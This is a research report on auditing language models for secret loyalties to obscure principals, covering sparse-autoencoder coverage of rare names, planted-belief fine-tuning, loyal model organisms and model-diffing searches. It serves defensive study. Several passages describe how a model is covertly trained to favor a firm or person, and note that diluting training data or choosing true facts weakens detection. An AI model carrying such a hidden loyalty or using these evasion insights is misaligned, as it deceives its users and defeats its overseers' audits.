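A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has no feature for a rare name, even if the language model can answer questions about it. In Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept needed to appear about once every 12 million tokens to have a 50% chance of having a feature in a dictionary of 34 million features. Researchers can add features for rarer subjects by training the SAE on more text about them, but they have to know which subjects they want to cover.

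### Why training favors common concepts

In the classic SAE design, training minimizes the average over all tokens of

$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $a_i$ is the amount of feature $i$. The first term is the squared error, and the second is a penalty on the amounts, which keeps most of them at zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Every direction has length 1.

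Suppose that a name adds a component of length $c$ to the hidden state, in a direction that no feature covers. This component adds $c^2$ to the error. If the SAE had a feature for the name, active by an amount $a$, the loss would be $(c-a)^2 + \lambda a$. The best amount is $a = c - \lambda/2$, which lowers the loss by $(c - \lambda/2)^2$ each time the name appears. For a name that makes up a share $p$ of all tokens, the average gain per token is

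$$G = p\,(c - \lambda/2)^2$$

With the invented values $c = 4$ and $\lambda = 2$, the loss is 16 without the feature. With the feature, the best amount is 3, which gives an error of 1 and a penalty of 6, so the loss falls by 9 to 7. For a concept seen once in a thousand tokens, the average reduction is 0.009 per token. For a name seen once in a hundred million tokens, it is only 0.00000009, although the feature still reduces the loss by 9 each time the name appears.

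An unlimited dictionary would include the rare name, because its feature lowers the loss a little. But a real dictionary has a fixed number of directions, and a common concept can use several. A second direction that separates two variants of the common concept might reduce the loss by only 0.01 per use. If it is used once per thousand tokens, its average reduction is still about 110 times that of the rare name's feature.

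The SAE also has few examples of the rare name to learn from. A billion tokens of training text would contain the common concept a million times and the name ten times. If the model represents the name so weakly that $c$ is below $\lambda/2$, a feature for it would not lower the loss at all.

TopK SAEs, a newer design, replace the penalty with a fixed number of active features per token, but the directions still compete for places. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, simulated this competition with ten groups of 80 concepts and a dictionary of 80 directions. The number of directions a group received was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4, so a group one-tenth as frequent as another received about 1/25 as many directions.

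### The missing London boroughs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on hidden states from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest SAE, even though the model could list every borough and name tens of streets in many of them.

The researchers searched for each concept by giving the model a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five most active features at the last token. Claude described each feature from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. A concept whose feature ranked sixth would count as missing, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher.

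The researchers then measured how coverage depends on frequency, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose names that are single words with few other meanings, and counted them in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The chance of finding a feature followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of frequency. It passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

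$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

where $N_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of features that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The others are called dead. The last column of the table applies this formula to the three dictionaries.

| Features in dictionary | Dead | Alive | Frequency for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
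| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | once in 12 million tokens |

Even some countries and territories would fall below the last of these frequencies. In Chan and colleagues' sample of about a billion tokens, the least mentioned appeared 26 times, or once in 38 million tokens. A firm with 100 mentions in 5 trillion tokens would appear once in 50 billion tokens. If the relation holds that far, a dictionary would need about 50 billion alive features to have an even chance of having one for the firm.

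A model can represent facts linearly at frequencies well below the dictionary's limit. Merullo and colleagues found nearly perfect linear maps in OLMo-7B for relations whose pairs co-occurred about 1,000 times in 2 trillion tokens, or once in 2 billion. That is about 170 times rarer than the limit for the largest Claude dictionary. The difference is smaller for single names, because each name also appears without the other. The two studies also used different models. Still, an SAE of this size probably leaves out much of what a model represents linearly.

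Rarity has similar effects in other SAEs. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that reconstruction error is lower for more frequent sequences of words. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) could not find a feature for birds with purple underparts in an SAE for an image model. Very few of the training images showed such birds.

### The model's training text and the SAE's

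Two frequencies could explain the missing boroughs: how often the language model saw a name in pretraining, which affects how well it learned the name, and how often the name appears in the SAE's training text. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two because they trained the SAEs on text very similar to the model's pretraining data. An auditor can't change what a finished model saw in pretraining, but can train a new SAE on different text.

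Adding text about a topic to a sparse autoencoder's training data can reveal features that a larger dictionary lacked. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the 34-million-feature dictionary had few features specific to biological weapons. The closest ones concerned materials for making things like bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers added synthetic text about bioweapons to the autoencoder's training data, without changing Claude 3 Sonnet itself. After that, the most useful feature for recognizing harmful prompts about biology was one for modifying pathogens, for example to help a virus evade defenses. Anthropic presented this as a preliminary result and did not report how many features the extra text added.

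*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports a similar result for a direction that controls whether a small chat model refuses a request. An SAE trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features, while one trained on chat data did much better. Both SAEs used hidden states from the same model, so the model's own training can't explain the difference. Neither study tested the name of a person or firm.

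### Adding features for rare subjects

Researchers have since developed ways to cover rare subjects that take less compute than building a dictionary with billions of features. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (*Decoding Dark Matter*, 2024) started with a few examples of a subject, retrieved similar passages from a large corpus, and continued training a general SAE on them. For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens of examples to 13.9 million tokens of training text. The resulting SAE had features for a much larger share of rare physics terms than one trained further on general text.

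They also tested whether a specialized SAE, trained on 8 million tokens retrieved with five example biographies, makes it easier to edit a model. They used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. After removing gender-related features, they tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 76.0% with the general SAE and 88.5% with the specialized one. When they retrained the classifier after removing the features, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

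Muhamed and colleagues also changed the way training averages the loss over a batch of $N$ tokens:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{tL_j}\right)$$

Here $L_j$ is the loss on token $j$. When $t$ is close to zero, $\tilde{L}$ is close to the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it is close to the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and a rare name has a loss of 16. A feature that cuts the name's loss to 7 lowers the ordinary average only from 1.15 to 1.06, but with $t = 1$ it lowers $\tilde{L}$ from 11.4 to 2.6. In a very small model, training with a large $t$ improved the reconstruction of rare tokens but slightly raised the average error.

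Another option is to train an SAE on one subject from the start. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, using about 50 million tokens of medical text and two Gemma 2 models. Their SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance in the hidden states than general-purpose SAEs for the same models. The remaining error was also harder to predict with a linear map, which suggests that the medical SAEs missed fewer linear features.

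Adapting a general SAE to one subject can make it worse at others. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the first SAE unchanged, training a small second one to reconstruct its errors, and adding the two outputs. With 1,024 extra features, the share of variance explained for a Qwen model rose from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian text and from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry. On general text, it changed by less than 1%. When the researchers instead retrained the whole SAE on United Nations debates, the share explained reached 0.850 on the debates but fell from 0.719 to 0.515 on general text.

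None of these experiments measured coverage of individual people or firms. They also used between 8 million and a billion tokens on each subject, whereas an obscure firm may have only a few web pages. An auditor could generate sentences that contain the firm's name, much as Anthropic generated text about bioweapons. If the relation from Claude 3 Sonnet applied to this added text, the name would need to appear about once per million tokens for an SAE with a million alive features, or 500 times in a training set of 500 million tokens.

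The resulting feature would not show that the model had learned anything about the firm. With enough repetition, an SAE could probably form a feature for an invented company name, because the name's tokens give its hidden states something in common. If the generated sentences describe the firm, the feature might also represent information from those sentences. To control for both, the auditor could replace the firm's name with an invented one in copies of the same sentences and compare the two features.

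These methods also depend on the choice of text. Muhamed and colleagues warn that poor starting examples may lead the SAE to miss relevant concepts. For example, an auditor who never suspected construction companies would have no reason to train an SAE on text about them.

### Which features recur between training runs

Chance also affects which rare concepts get a feature. An SAE starts from random values, so two SAEs trained on the same hidden states can learn different features. Song and colleagues measured this with TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each SAE had 16,384 features and trained on 500 million tokens. The researchers paired each feature in one run with a feature in another and computed the cosine similarity of the two directions, where 1 means identical.

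| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Some of the rarest features recurred much more closely than others, and their similarity had a standard deviation of 0.28. Paired features with low similarity usually represented different things. A language model rated how closely the descriptions of paired features matched on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with a similarity below about 0.11.

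Even the rarest features here activate far more often than an obscure firm is mentioned. A firm mentioned once per 50 billion tokens would have about a 1% chance of appearing in the SAE's 500 million training tokens.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found much less overlap between runs. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred. TopK SAEs depended more on the random starting values than SAEs with the classic penalty did. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found TopK among the most consistent designs, with an average similarity of 0.80. They used a smaller model and dictionary, and chose the settings that gave the most consistent features for each design, so their result is closer to a best case.

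An auditor who finds no feature for a suspect should train more than one SAE before drawing conclusions. A match can also be misleading. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that scores for matching features to labeled concepts rose with dictionary size, even for an untrained SAE. A larger dictionary makes accidental matches more likely, so the auditor should run the same search for invented names.

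### Known and unknown suspects

If an auditor already suspects a particular firm, an SAE may not be the best tool. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting or changing known ones. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks, including recognizing the names of basketball players. Classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the hidden states directly. This is unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the hidden state it comes from.

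SAEs also did worse in some tests of steering, which means editing hidden states to change a model's output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes a test of making a model answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the hidden states scored 84.5 and one computed from SAE features scored 42.3, although the two methods edited different layers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that newer work has had better results using SAEs with known concepts, especially when cost matters.

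SAEs are useful for discovery because researchers don't have to name a concept in advance. For example, researchers found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with that word. They could then confirm the feature's role by intervening on the model. Peng and colleagues point out that unreliable features are less of a problem when researchers can test a discovered concept by other means.

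Discovery matters most in an audit when the auditors have no suspect. But an SAE is unlikely to have a feature for an obscure principal, so auditors may not be able to discover one this way. The argument for using SAEs to find unknowns is therefore stronger for common concepts and famous principals than for a regional construction company.

### What a missing feature shows

A missing feature for a name is evidence about the model only if the SAE would probably have learned one if the model represented the name. The largest Claude dictionary almost always had features for frequently mentioned chemical elements, so a missing feature for one of those elements would be surprising. An SAE trained on ordinary text would almost certainly lack a feature for a firm mentioned once in 50 billion tokens, even if someone had trained the model to favor the firm, because that training does not make the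 firm's name more common in the SAE's training text.

The SAE may still represent the name with several broader features. Templeton and colleagues give the example that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. For the construction company, the active features might include those for its industry and region, and the general features for known and unknown names. The combination might identify the firm even though no single feature would.

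A feature can also exist but fail to activate when it should. *SAEBench* (2025) describes how a feature for words starting with S might activate on 95% of such words but not on the rest, because more specific features have absorbed its role for those words. Similarly, a general feature for companies might not activate on a company that has its own feature.

SAEs also miss concepts for reasons other than rarity. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) found that each SAE design builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged and systematically misses concepts that don't fit it. Lamsiyah and colleagues say that a search for a concept may fail because of the choice of hidden states, the limits on the dictionary, the training data or how the SAE computes its activations.

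An auditor can test whether the SAE has lost information about a firm by choosing a fact about the firm that the model completes correctly, replacing the hidden state at the firm's name with the SAE's reconstruction, and running the remaining layers. If the model still gives the right answer, the information may be in a combination of other features, or earlier layers may already have copied it to later tokens. If the answer changes, the reconstruction may have left out information about the firm, or its errors may have disrupted the model more generally. Running the same test on well-known firms would help distinguish these last two explanations.

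## Would a search built on famous names miss a little-known principal?

It could. Evidence shows that models represent facts about rare entities less reliably than facts about famous ones. But that doesn't establish that a loyalty to a rare entity is harder to find, because the training that creates the loyalty also changes the model.

### The argument in four steps

1. Facts about rare entities are less likely to have a linear representation, and rare names are less likely to have an SAE feature.
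2. Researchers develop their search methods on famous names and set the thresholds there.
3. A loyalty to a rare principal gives a weaker signal in such a search than the same loyalty to a famous one.
4. A threshold that catches most famous principals will therefore miss more of the rare ones.

Merullo and colleagues' thresholds and the missing London boroughs support the starting point. But most of that evidence compares whole relations rather than single names, and there are exceptions. For example, a model represented the constellations of rarely mentioned stars partly linearly.

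So far, researchers have mostly worked with famous names. Yona and colleagues looked for entity neurons among 200 popular entities, and Ferrando and colleagues dropped every name for which a model got exactly one fact right. Auditors could choose other test names.

Most of the argument rests on the claim that a loyalty to a rare principal gives a weaker signal, and none of the experiments above tests it. As a simplification, we can write the hidden state at the principal's name after tampering as

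$$h' = h + u$$

where $h$ is the hidden state that the untampered model would produce and $u$ is the change that the tampering made. Rarity weakens the information in $h$. This is a problem for an auditor who starts by looking up the firm's SAE feature, because there probably isn't one. An auditor whose method picks up $u$ has a problem only if $u$ is also weaker for rare names.

The search might miss a little-known principal, because training could attach part of the change to tokens that the firm's name shares with other names, or to the surrounding text. But $u$ could be just as strong for a rare name, since a model can learn to treat a name favorably without learning much else about it.

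### Does a model have to know whom it serves?

The main reply to this worry is that a model can't serve a principal without representing who the principal is and what it wants. If the model learned this in pretraining, it represents the principal better than the principal's obscurity suggests. If not, the model has to learn it from the tampering, which adds to its exposure to the principal.

An essay on secret loyalties argued that a model must learn to represent the principal and work out what serves its interests in new situations, which should take more training data than learning a simple trigger. A reader on the forum LessWrong strongly disagreed. The reader argued that if a prompt told a model it was secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party, the model would already know what the party is, roughly what it wants and how a covert supporter would act. The reader thought the same was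 true of far more obscure organizations. Even with an invented pipefitters' union, the reader expected the model's actions to be only a little less predictable.

The author accepted the point about knowledge but thought the hard part was giving a model the disposition to pursue the principal's interests unprompted, across many situations, through training data alone. The reader expected even that to take fairly little data, because pretraining text includes many people with undisclosed agendas, such as advertisers and propagandists. Neither had measured this, and both wanted experiments.

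The tampering might take only a few examples if the reader is right, which would leave the principal's name rare, but it would take many if the author is right, and the name would then no longer be rare for that model.

The reply also seems to overstate how much a model needs to learn about a principal. A regional construction company mostly wants what any construction company wants, which is to win contracts and keep its rivals from winning them. A model that has learned to connect the name with that type of business could infer the rest, or look it up if it can search.

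Obscurity does rule out one method, which is to train a model on details about the principal without naming it. The reader cited an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking details of Adolf Hitler's life, without his name, and the model answered as Hitler. This can work only if the model already connects the details with the person. For an obscure firm, the training text would probably have to include the firm's name, so an auditor with access to that text could search for names that appear unusually often.

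### What teaching new facts does to a model

Models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning, which supports the idea that teaching a model about an obscure principal takes extra exposure. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured this with Google's PaLM 2-S. The researchers collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and classified a fact as unknown if all 170 were wrong. By this standard, 36% of the facts in their dataset were unknown.

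They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. After five to ten passes, when the model did best on held-out questions, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it answered every training question correctly, so it could learn the unknown facts but needed much more repetition.

Zucchet and colleagues offer a partial explanation. As soon as their models had learned facts about some people, the models made confident but wrong predictions about people they had never seen. Correcting these predictions took many more training steps.

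Learning the new facts also damaged what PaLM 2-S could already do. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that it had reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. They summarized the effect with a formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

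Here $k$ is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has fitted, and $u$ is the same fraction for unknown examples. The formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy.

An auditor can't rely on seeing such damage after tampering. If unknown facts make up 1% of the training set, the formula predicts that learning them all would lower accuracy by 0.08 percentage points, which is too small a drop for any ordinary test to detect.

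The experiment is weaker evidence about rare names than about unfamiliar facts. A fact about a famous person counts as unknown if the model always gets it wrong, and Gekhman and colleagues don't separate these facts from facts about obscure people. They also used only one model.

A different side effect might be more useful for finding a principal. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which names a model had just learned as answers became much more probable even in irrelevant contexts. If this also happens when someone trains a loyalty into a model, the principal's name might become too probable in unrelated text. An auditor could check for this by comparing the name's probability with those of other names that should be about equally rare.

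### How deeply planted facts take hold

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B to see whether the model would treat them like facts it had learned in pretraining. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, another model wrote thousands of documents in which it was true, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on them.

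In runs with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, the claims typically took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. If teaching a model about an obscure firm took that many documents, a firm with 100 mentions in the pretraining text would gain at least 2,000 to 10,000 more, or 20 to 100 times its original count. This would put it around or above the 1,000 to 4,000 co-occurrences at which Merullo and colleagues found reliable linear representations. The comparison is rough because they counted how often pairs of names appeared together in pretraining.

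The true number for a firm could be much lower, because less plausible claims needed more documents and facts about a little-known firm rarely contradict anything the model has learned. A loyalty might also require few facts.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, invented or absent, and the model accepted the claims about equally often in all three cases. But these names mostly lent the claims authority, and the researchers did not vary the fame of the claims' subjects, which would be closer to varying the fame of a principal.

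Inside the model, most of the planted claims resembled genuine knowledge. Except for the most absurd claims, a probe fitted to ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false.

A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 planted falsehoods and 20 planted truths. The researchers searched for any direction that separated false statements from true ones, including on a topic left out of the fitting. The search exposed most of the falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events.

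The later events resemble an obscure principal in that little or no earlier training text contradicts the new information. An auditor should therefore not expect planted facts about a small firm to look artificial. A probe for falsehood is also the wrong tool if the planted facts are true, such as the firm's real address and owners.

The training left other signs. When the researchers asked the models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often mentioned the planted topic. This is probably because the synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the question might not work on a model trained on different documents. The topic was also visible when the researchers compared the original and fine-tuned models' hidden states on unrelated text, though less so when the training mixed in ordinary web pages.

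These experiments planted facts, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not test value-laden beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model trained this way may still be playing a role, or may show the belief only in some contexts. A loyalty could also depend on context, so an auditor should test the name in realistic tasks as well as on its own.

### Loyal models and matched controls

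The most direct evidence on loyalties to unknown names comes from a small sprint project. *LoyalLens* (2vane, 2026) compared matched controls with models trained to favor a fictional principal. The two training sets differed only in about 120 tokens in the answers, which favored the principal in one set and were neutral in the other.

A linear probe distinguished the loyal model's hidden states from its control's with an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts unrelated to the principal. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random hidden state from the loyal model higher than a random one from the control, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result held for two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

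The principals were fictional, so the models could not have learned much, if anything, about them in pretraining. The change $u$ was still easy to detect, which is evidence that a search does not need a well-known principal.

The probe's perfect score is weak evidence that it detects loyalty, because any consistent difference between the two models would produce the same score. 2vane replies that the two training sets differ only in the answers about the principal, so only the loyalty can explain the separation. This argument shows where the difference came from, but not that the probe detects loyalty itself. Changing 120 tokens about cooking might make two models just as easy to separate. An auditor would also rarely have a control that matches the suspect model so closely.

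The direction that 2vane found for one principal did not work for another. If this is true in general, auditors can't find a "loyalty direction" using a famous government and then apply it to an obscure firm. But rarity can't explain the failure, since all the principals were fictional, and the same direction might fail just as badly on a second famous government.

The models may not have been fully loyal either. They favored the principal by the same amount regardless of how much the principal had at stake. 2vane interprets this as liking the principal without treating its interests as a reason to act. A model that planned on a principal's behalf might have quite different internals.

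The results from two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters show only that loyalty to an unknown name can leave a detectable difference. The comparison included no famous principals, so it can't show whether the difference is smaller for rare names. Much larger models may also behave differently.

In another sprint project, *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 released ten models loyal to real principals, each with a matched control, all based on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The principals are four nation-states, two corporations, an AI company executive, a political leader and two ideologies or movements. Researchers can use the set to test whether a probe transfers better within a category than between categories. Because xero91 withholds the principals' names, other researchers can't compare the results for famous and lesser-known ones.

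### Can auditors list the plausible principals?

If auditors could list every plausible principal, they could test each one and would not need a method for discovering unknown names. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that because a secret loyalty has a specific principal, defenders have a starting point that they lack against other kinds of misalignment. A 2026 experiment found that questioning a model worked better when auditors knew the principal, although detection remained low.

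The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 high-priority principals, including senior officials of adversarial and allied states and the leaders of AI companies. Adding the technical staff with access to training infrastructure brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. The essay describes either number as small enough to test.

The short list consists mostly of famous people, for whom existing methods should work best. It also covers leaders within AI projects, whom Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names as the greatest risk, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries.

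Rare names become a problem again with the longer list. The 25 high-priority principals make up only 1% to 5% of it, and most of the others are probably engineers and researchers without a Wikipedia page. In Li's test, models seldom recognized computer scientists with few citations.

Such a list also rests on the assumption that only people with power or inside access can tamper with a model. That is reasonable if tampering requires control of the training process, but less safe if someone can do it by planting text that a developer later collects, since many more people can publish text online. A listed government might also act through an unlisted company. The regional construction company would be missing from both versions of the list, but its absence would not be evidence against the model being loyal to it.

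If a direction works for only one principal, as 2vane found, an auditor might have to train a loyal model and a control for every suspect. This seems feasible for 25 names but would take a lot of compute for 2,000, especially with large models. Even then, a direction found in the auditor's own loyal model might not work on a loyal model that someone else trained.

Changing the name in a scenario takes less work. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes such a test from a July 2026 hackathon run by the research organization Apart Research. The author gave a model business and legal scenarios that were identical except for whether they named a target entity or a control. The model recommended strict scrutiny for the control but played down concerns about the target's market power.

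The test covered one model and a small set of scenarios. The method also needs a name to test, and it needs a control name of similar frequency because Chan and colleagues found a bias toward common names.

### A search of 10,000 names

Suppose an auditor searches a model for loyalty to any of 10,000 names, of which 200 are famous and 9,800 little known. The rates in this example are invented. The search gives each name a score. Scores for names the model is not loyal to follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The auditor sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of these names exceed by chance.

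If loyalty to a famous principal raises that principal's score by 3.6 on average, the search flags the principal 90% of the time. If loyalty to a little-known principal raises the score by only half as much, the search flags that principal just 30% of the time.

| | Famous | Little known |
|---|---|---|
| Names searched | 200 | 9,800 |
| Expected false alarms | 2 | 98 |
| Chance of flagging a true principal | 90% | 30% |
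| Chance of missing a true principal | 10% | 70% |

The search produces about 100 false alarms whether or not the model is loyal to anyone. If the search does flag one true principal, the auditor still has to distinguish it from those false alarms. At the same rate, the essay's list of 2,000 names would give about 20 false alarms, and its list of 25 would usually give none.

Suppose further that the auditor examines every flagged name and can always tell which are false alarms. Before the search, the auditor thought there was a 2% chance of a loyalty to one of the famous names and a 2% chance of a loyalty to one of the little-known ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a loyalty to a little-known name is

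$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.7}{0.96 + 0.02 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.7} \approx 1.4\%$$

The corresponding chance for a famous name is 0.2%. The same negative result therefore lowers the estimated risk from famous principals by about nine-tenths, but lowers it by less than a third for little-known ones.

The auditor could lower the threshold for little-known names. Reaching 90% detection would require lowering it to about 0.52, which would raise false alarms among these names from 98 to about 2,950. The audit may not have the resources to examine that many names closely.

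A lower threshold would cause far fewer false alarms if the ordinary scores of little-known names also varied only half as much as those of famous names. At the original threshold, the search would then flag a little-known principal only 15% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Halving the threshold would restore the 90% detection rate and the 1% false-alarm rate.

An auditor can check which case applies by running the search on a few thousand little-known names in a model that nobody has tampered with, so they don't need a loyal model. If about 1% of the names exceed the threshold, their scores vary about as much as those of famous names, and a lower threshold will bring many more false alarms. If almost none do, the threshold is too high for little-known names, and the auditor can lower it without adding many false alarms.

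## Which searches do not depend on how well known the principal is?

Searches that compare a model with an earlier version of itself don't need the principal's name or require the principal to be famous. In tests, they have usually revealed what a narrow round of fine-tuning was about. But most of those tests used models in which the change was unusually easy to see, and none compared famous principals with obscure ones.

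The table sorts audit methods by whether the auditor has to supply a name.

| Method | Needs a name? | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about a suspect, or swapping names in a scenario | Yes | Chat |
| Looking up a name's SAE feature | Yes | Hidden states and an SAE |
| Fitting a probe for loyalty to one principal | Yes | Hidden states, plus a matched control model |
| Open-ended questioning | No | Chat, sometimes with control over how the answer begins |
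| Comparing hidden states before and after training | No | Parameters of both versions |
| Comparing output scores before and after training | No | Next-token scores from both versions |
| Training the model to describe its own fine-tuning | No | Parameters, plus hundreds of fine-tuned models with known behaviors |
| Screening the training data | No | Training data |

### Subtracting one model from another

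If tampering changes a hidden state from $h$ to $h + u$, an auditor who has both versions of the model can find $u$ by subtraction, however weak the information in $h$ is. This is a form of model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a three-step search in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

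They first ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the hidden states in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position $j$, they averaged the differences:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\right)$$

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning. Averaging over them mostly cancels out changes specific to one text and leaves any shift common to all of them.

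The researchers then decoded this average into words. They gave the model a prompt in which several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word again. They replaced the hidden state at the last token with a scaled copy of $\bar{\delta}_j$ and recorded which token the model predicted next. Because each word in the prompt is repeated, the prediction indicates which word the vector most resembles. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".

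In the last step, the researchers added a multiple of $\bar{\delta}_j$ to the hidden state at every token while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests. They made the multiple as large as they could without making the text incoherent. One model had been trained only on sequences of numbers, which had given it a preference for cats. With the multiple added, its response to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist included a "cozy cat coffee".

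Minder and colleagues then gave the decoded tokens and altered answers to GPT-5, which acted as an investigating agent and could send five more prompts to both versions. It identified the broad objective of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best agent with only chat access identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent also got enough details right to score at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

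The 30% figure matters more for secret loyalties. Learning that a model's fine-tuning was about construction would narrow the search, but the auditor would still have to find out which firm the model favors. None of the 33 models was loyal to a person or company.

The earlier version doesn't have to come from immediately before the tampering. On ten of the models, the agent did about as well with a version from before chat training, even though the difference then also included everything the model had learned in that stage. If the tampering happened during pretraining, though, there may be no clean earlier version to subtract.

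### Why the signal may be unrealistically clear

Minder and colleagues warn that their models are poor proxies for realistically trained ones. When every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples better by shifting its representations toward cakes regardless of the input. When the researchers removed this shift to test the explanation, the models predicted the fine-tuning text less well, but two of the three predicted ordinary web text better, as one would expect if the shift came from overfitting.

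Mixing other text into the training data weakened the signal. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents clearly reduced it, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Some models also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, so dilution can work against the attacker. Broad chat training produced little or no signal.

Averaging over unrelated text could also miss a loyalty that changes the hidden states only when a text mentions the favored firm or its business, because random web pages would almost never mention either.

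### Comparing output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the models' outputs. For each possible next token $v$ after a text $x$, they compute

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{after}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{before}}(x)$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the logit, the score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. With the recommended settings, the method uses the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 web texts, for a total of 30,000 contexts. For each context, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear in.

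Log-probabilities would give the same lists as logits, because the conversion subtracts the same number from every token's score in a given context. But the auditor would need them for the whole vocabulary, since a token's score can rise a lot and the token can still be improbable. The two versions also have to share a tokenizer.

Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the hidden-state method at every dilution tested, up to two web texts per fine-tuning text. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a copy of a model that Anthropic had built for an auditing exercise and that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, such as that recipes with chocolate score higher. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. But the researchers already had the list of beliefs, and an auditor who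 saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out what it meant.

The choice of text affected what the method found. With Spanish and multilingual text, it found color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and with mathematics problems it found a belief about odds. An auditor could similarly use planning notices, tenders and local news from many regions, which might reveal a favored construction firm that nobody had suspected.

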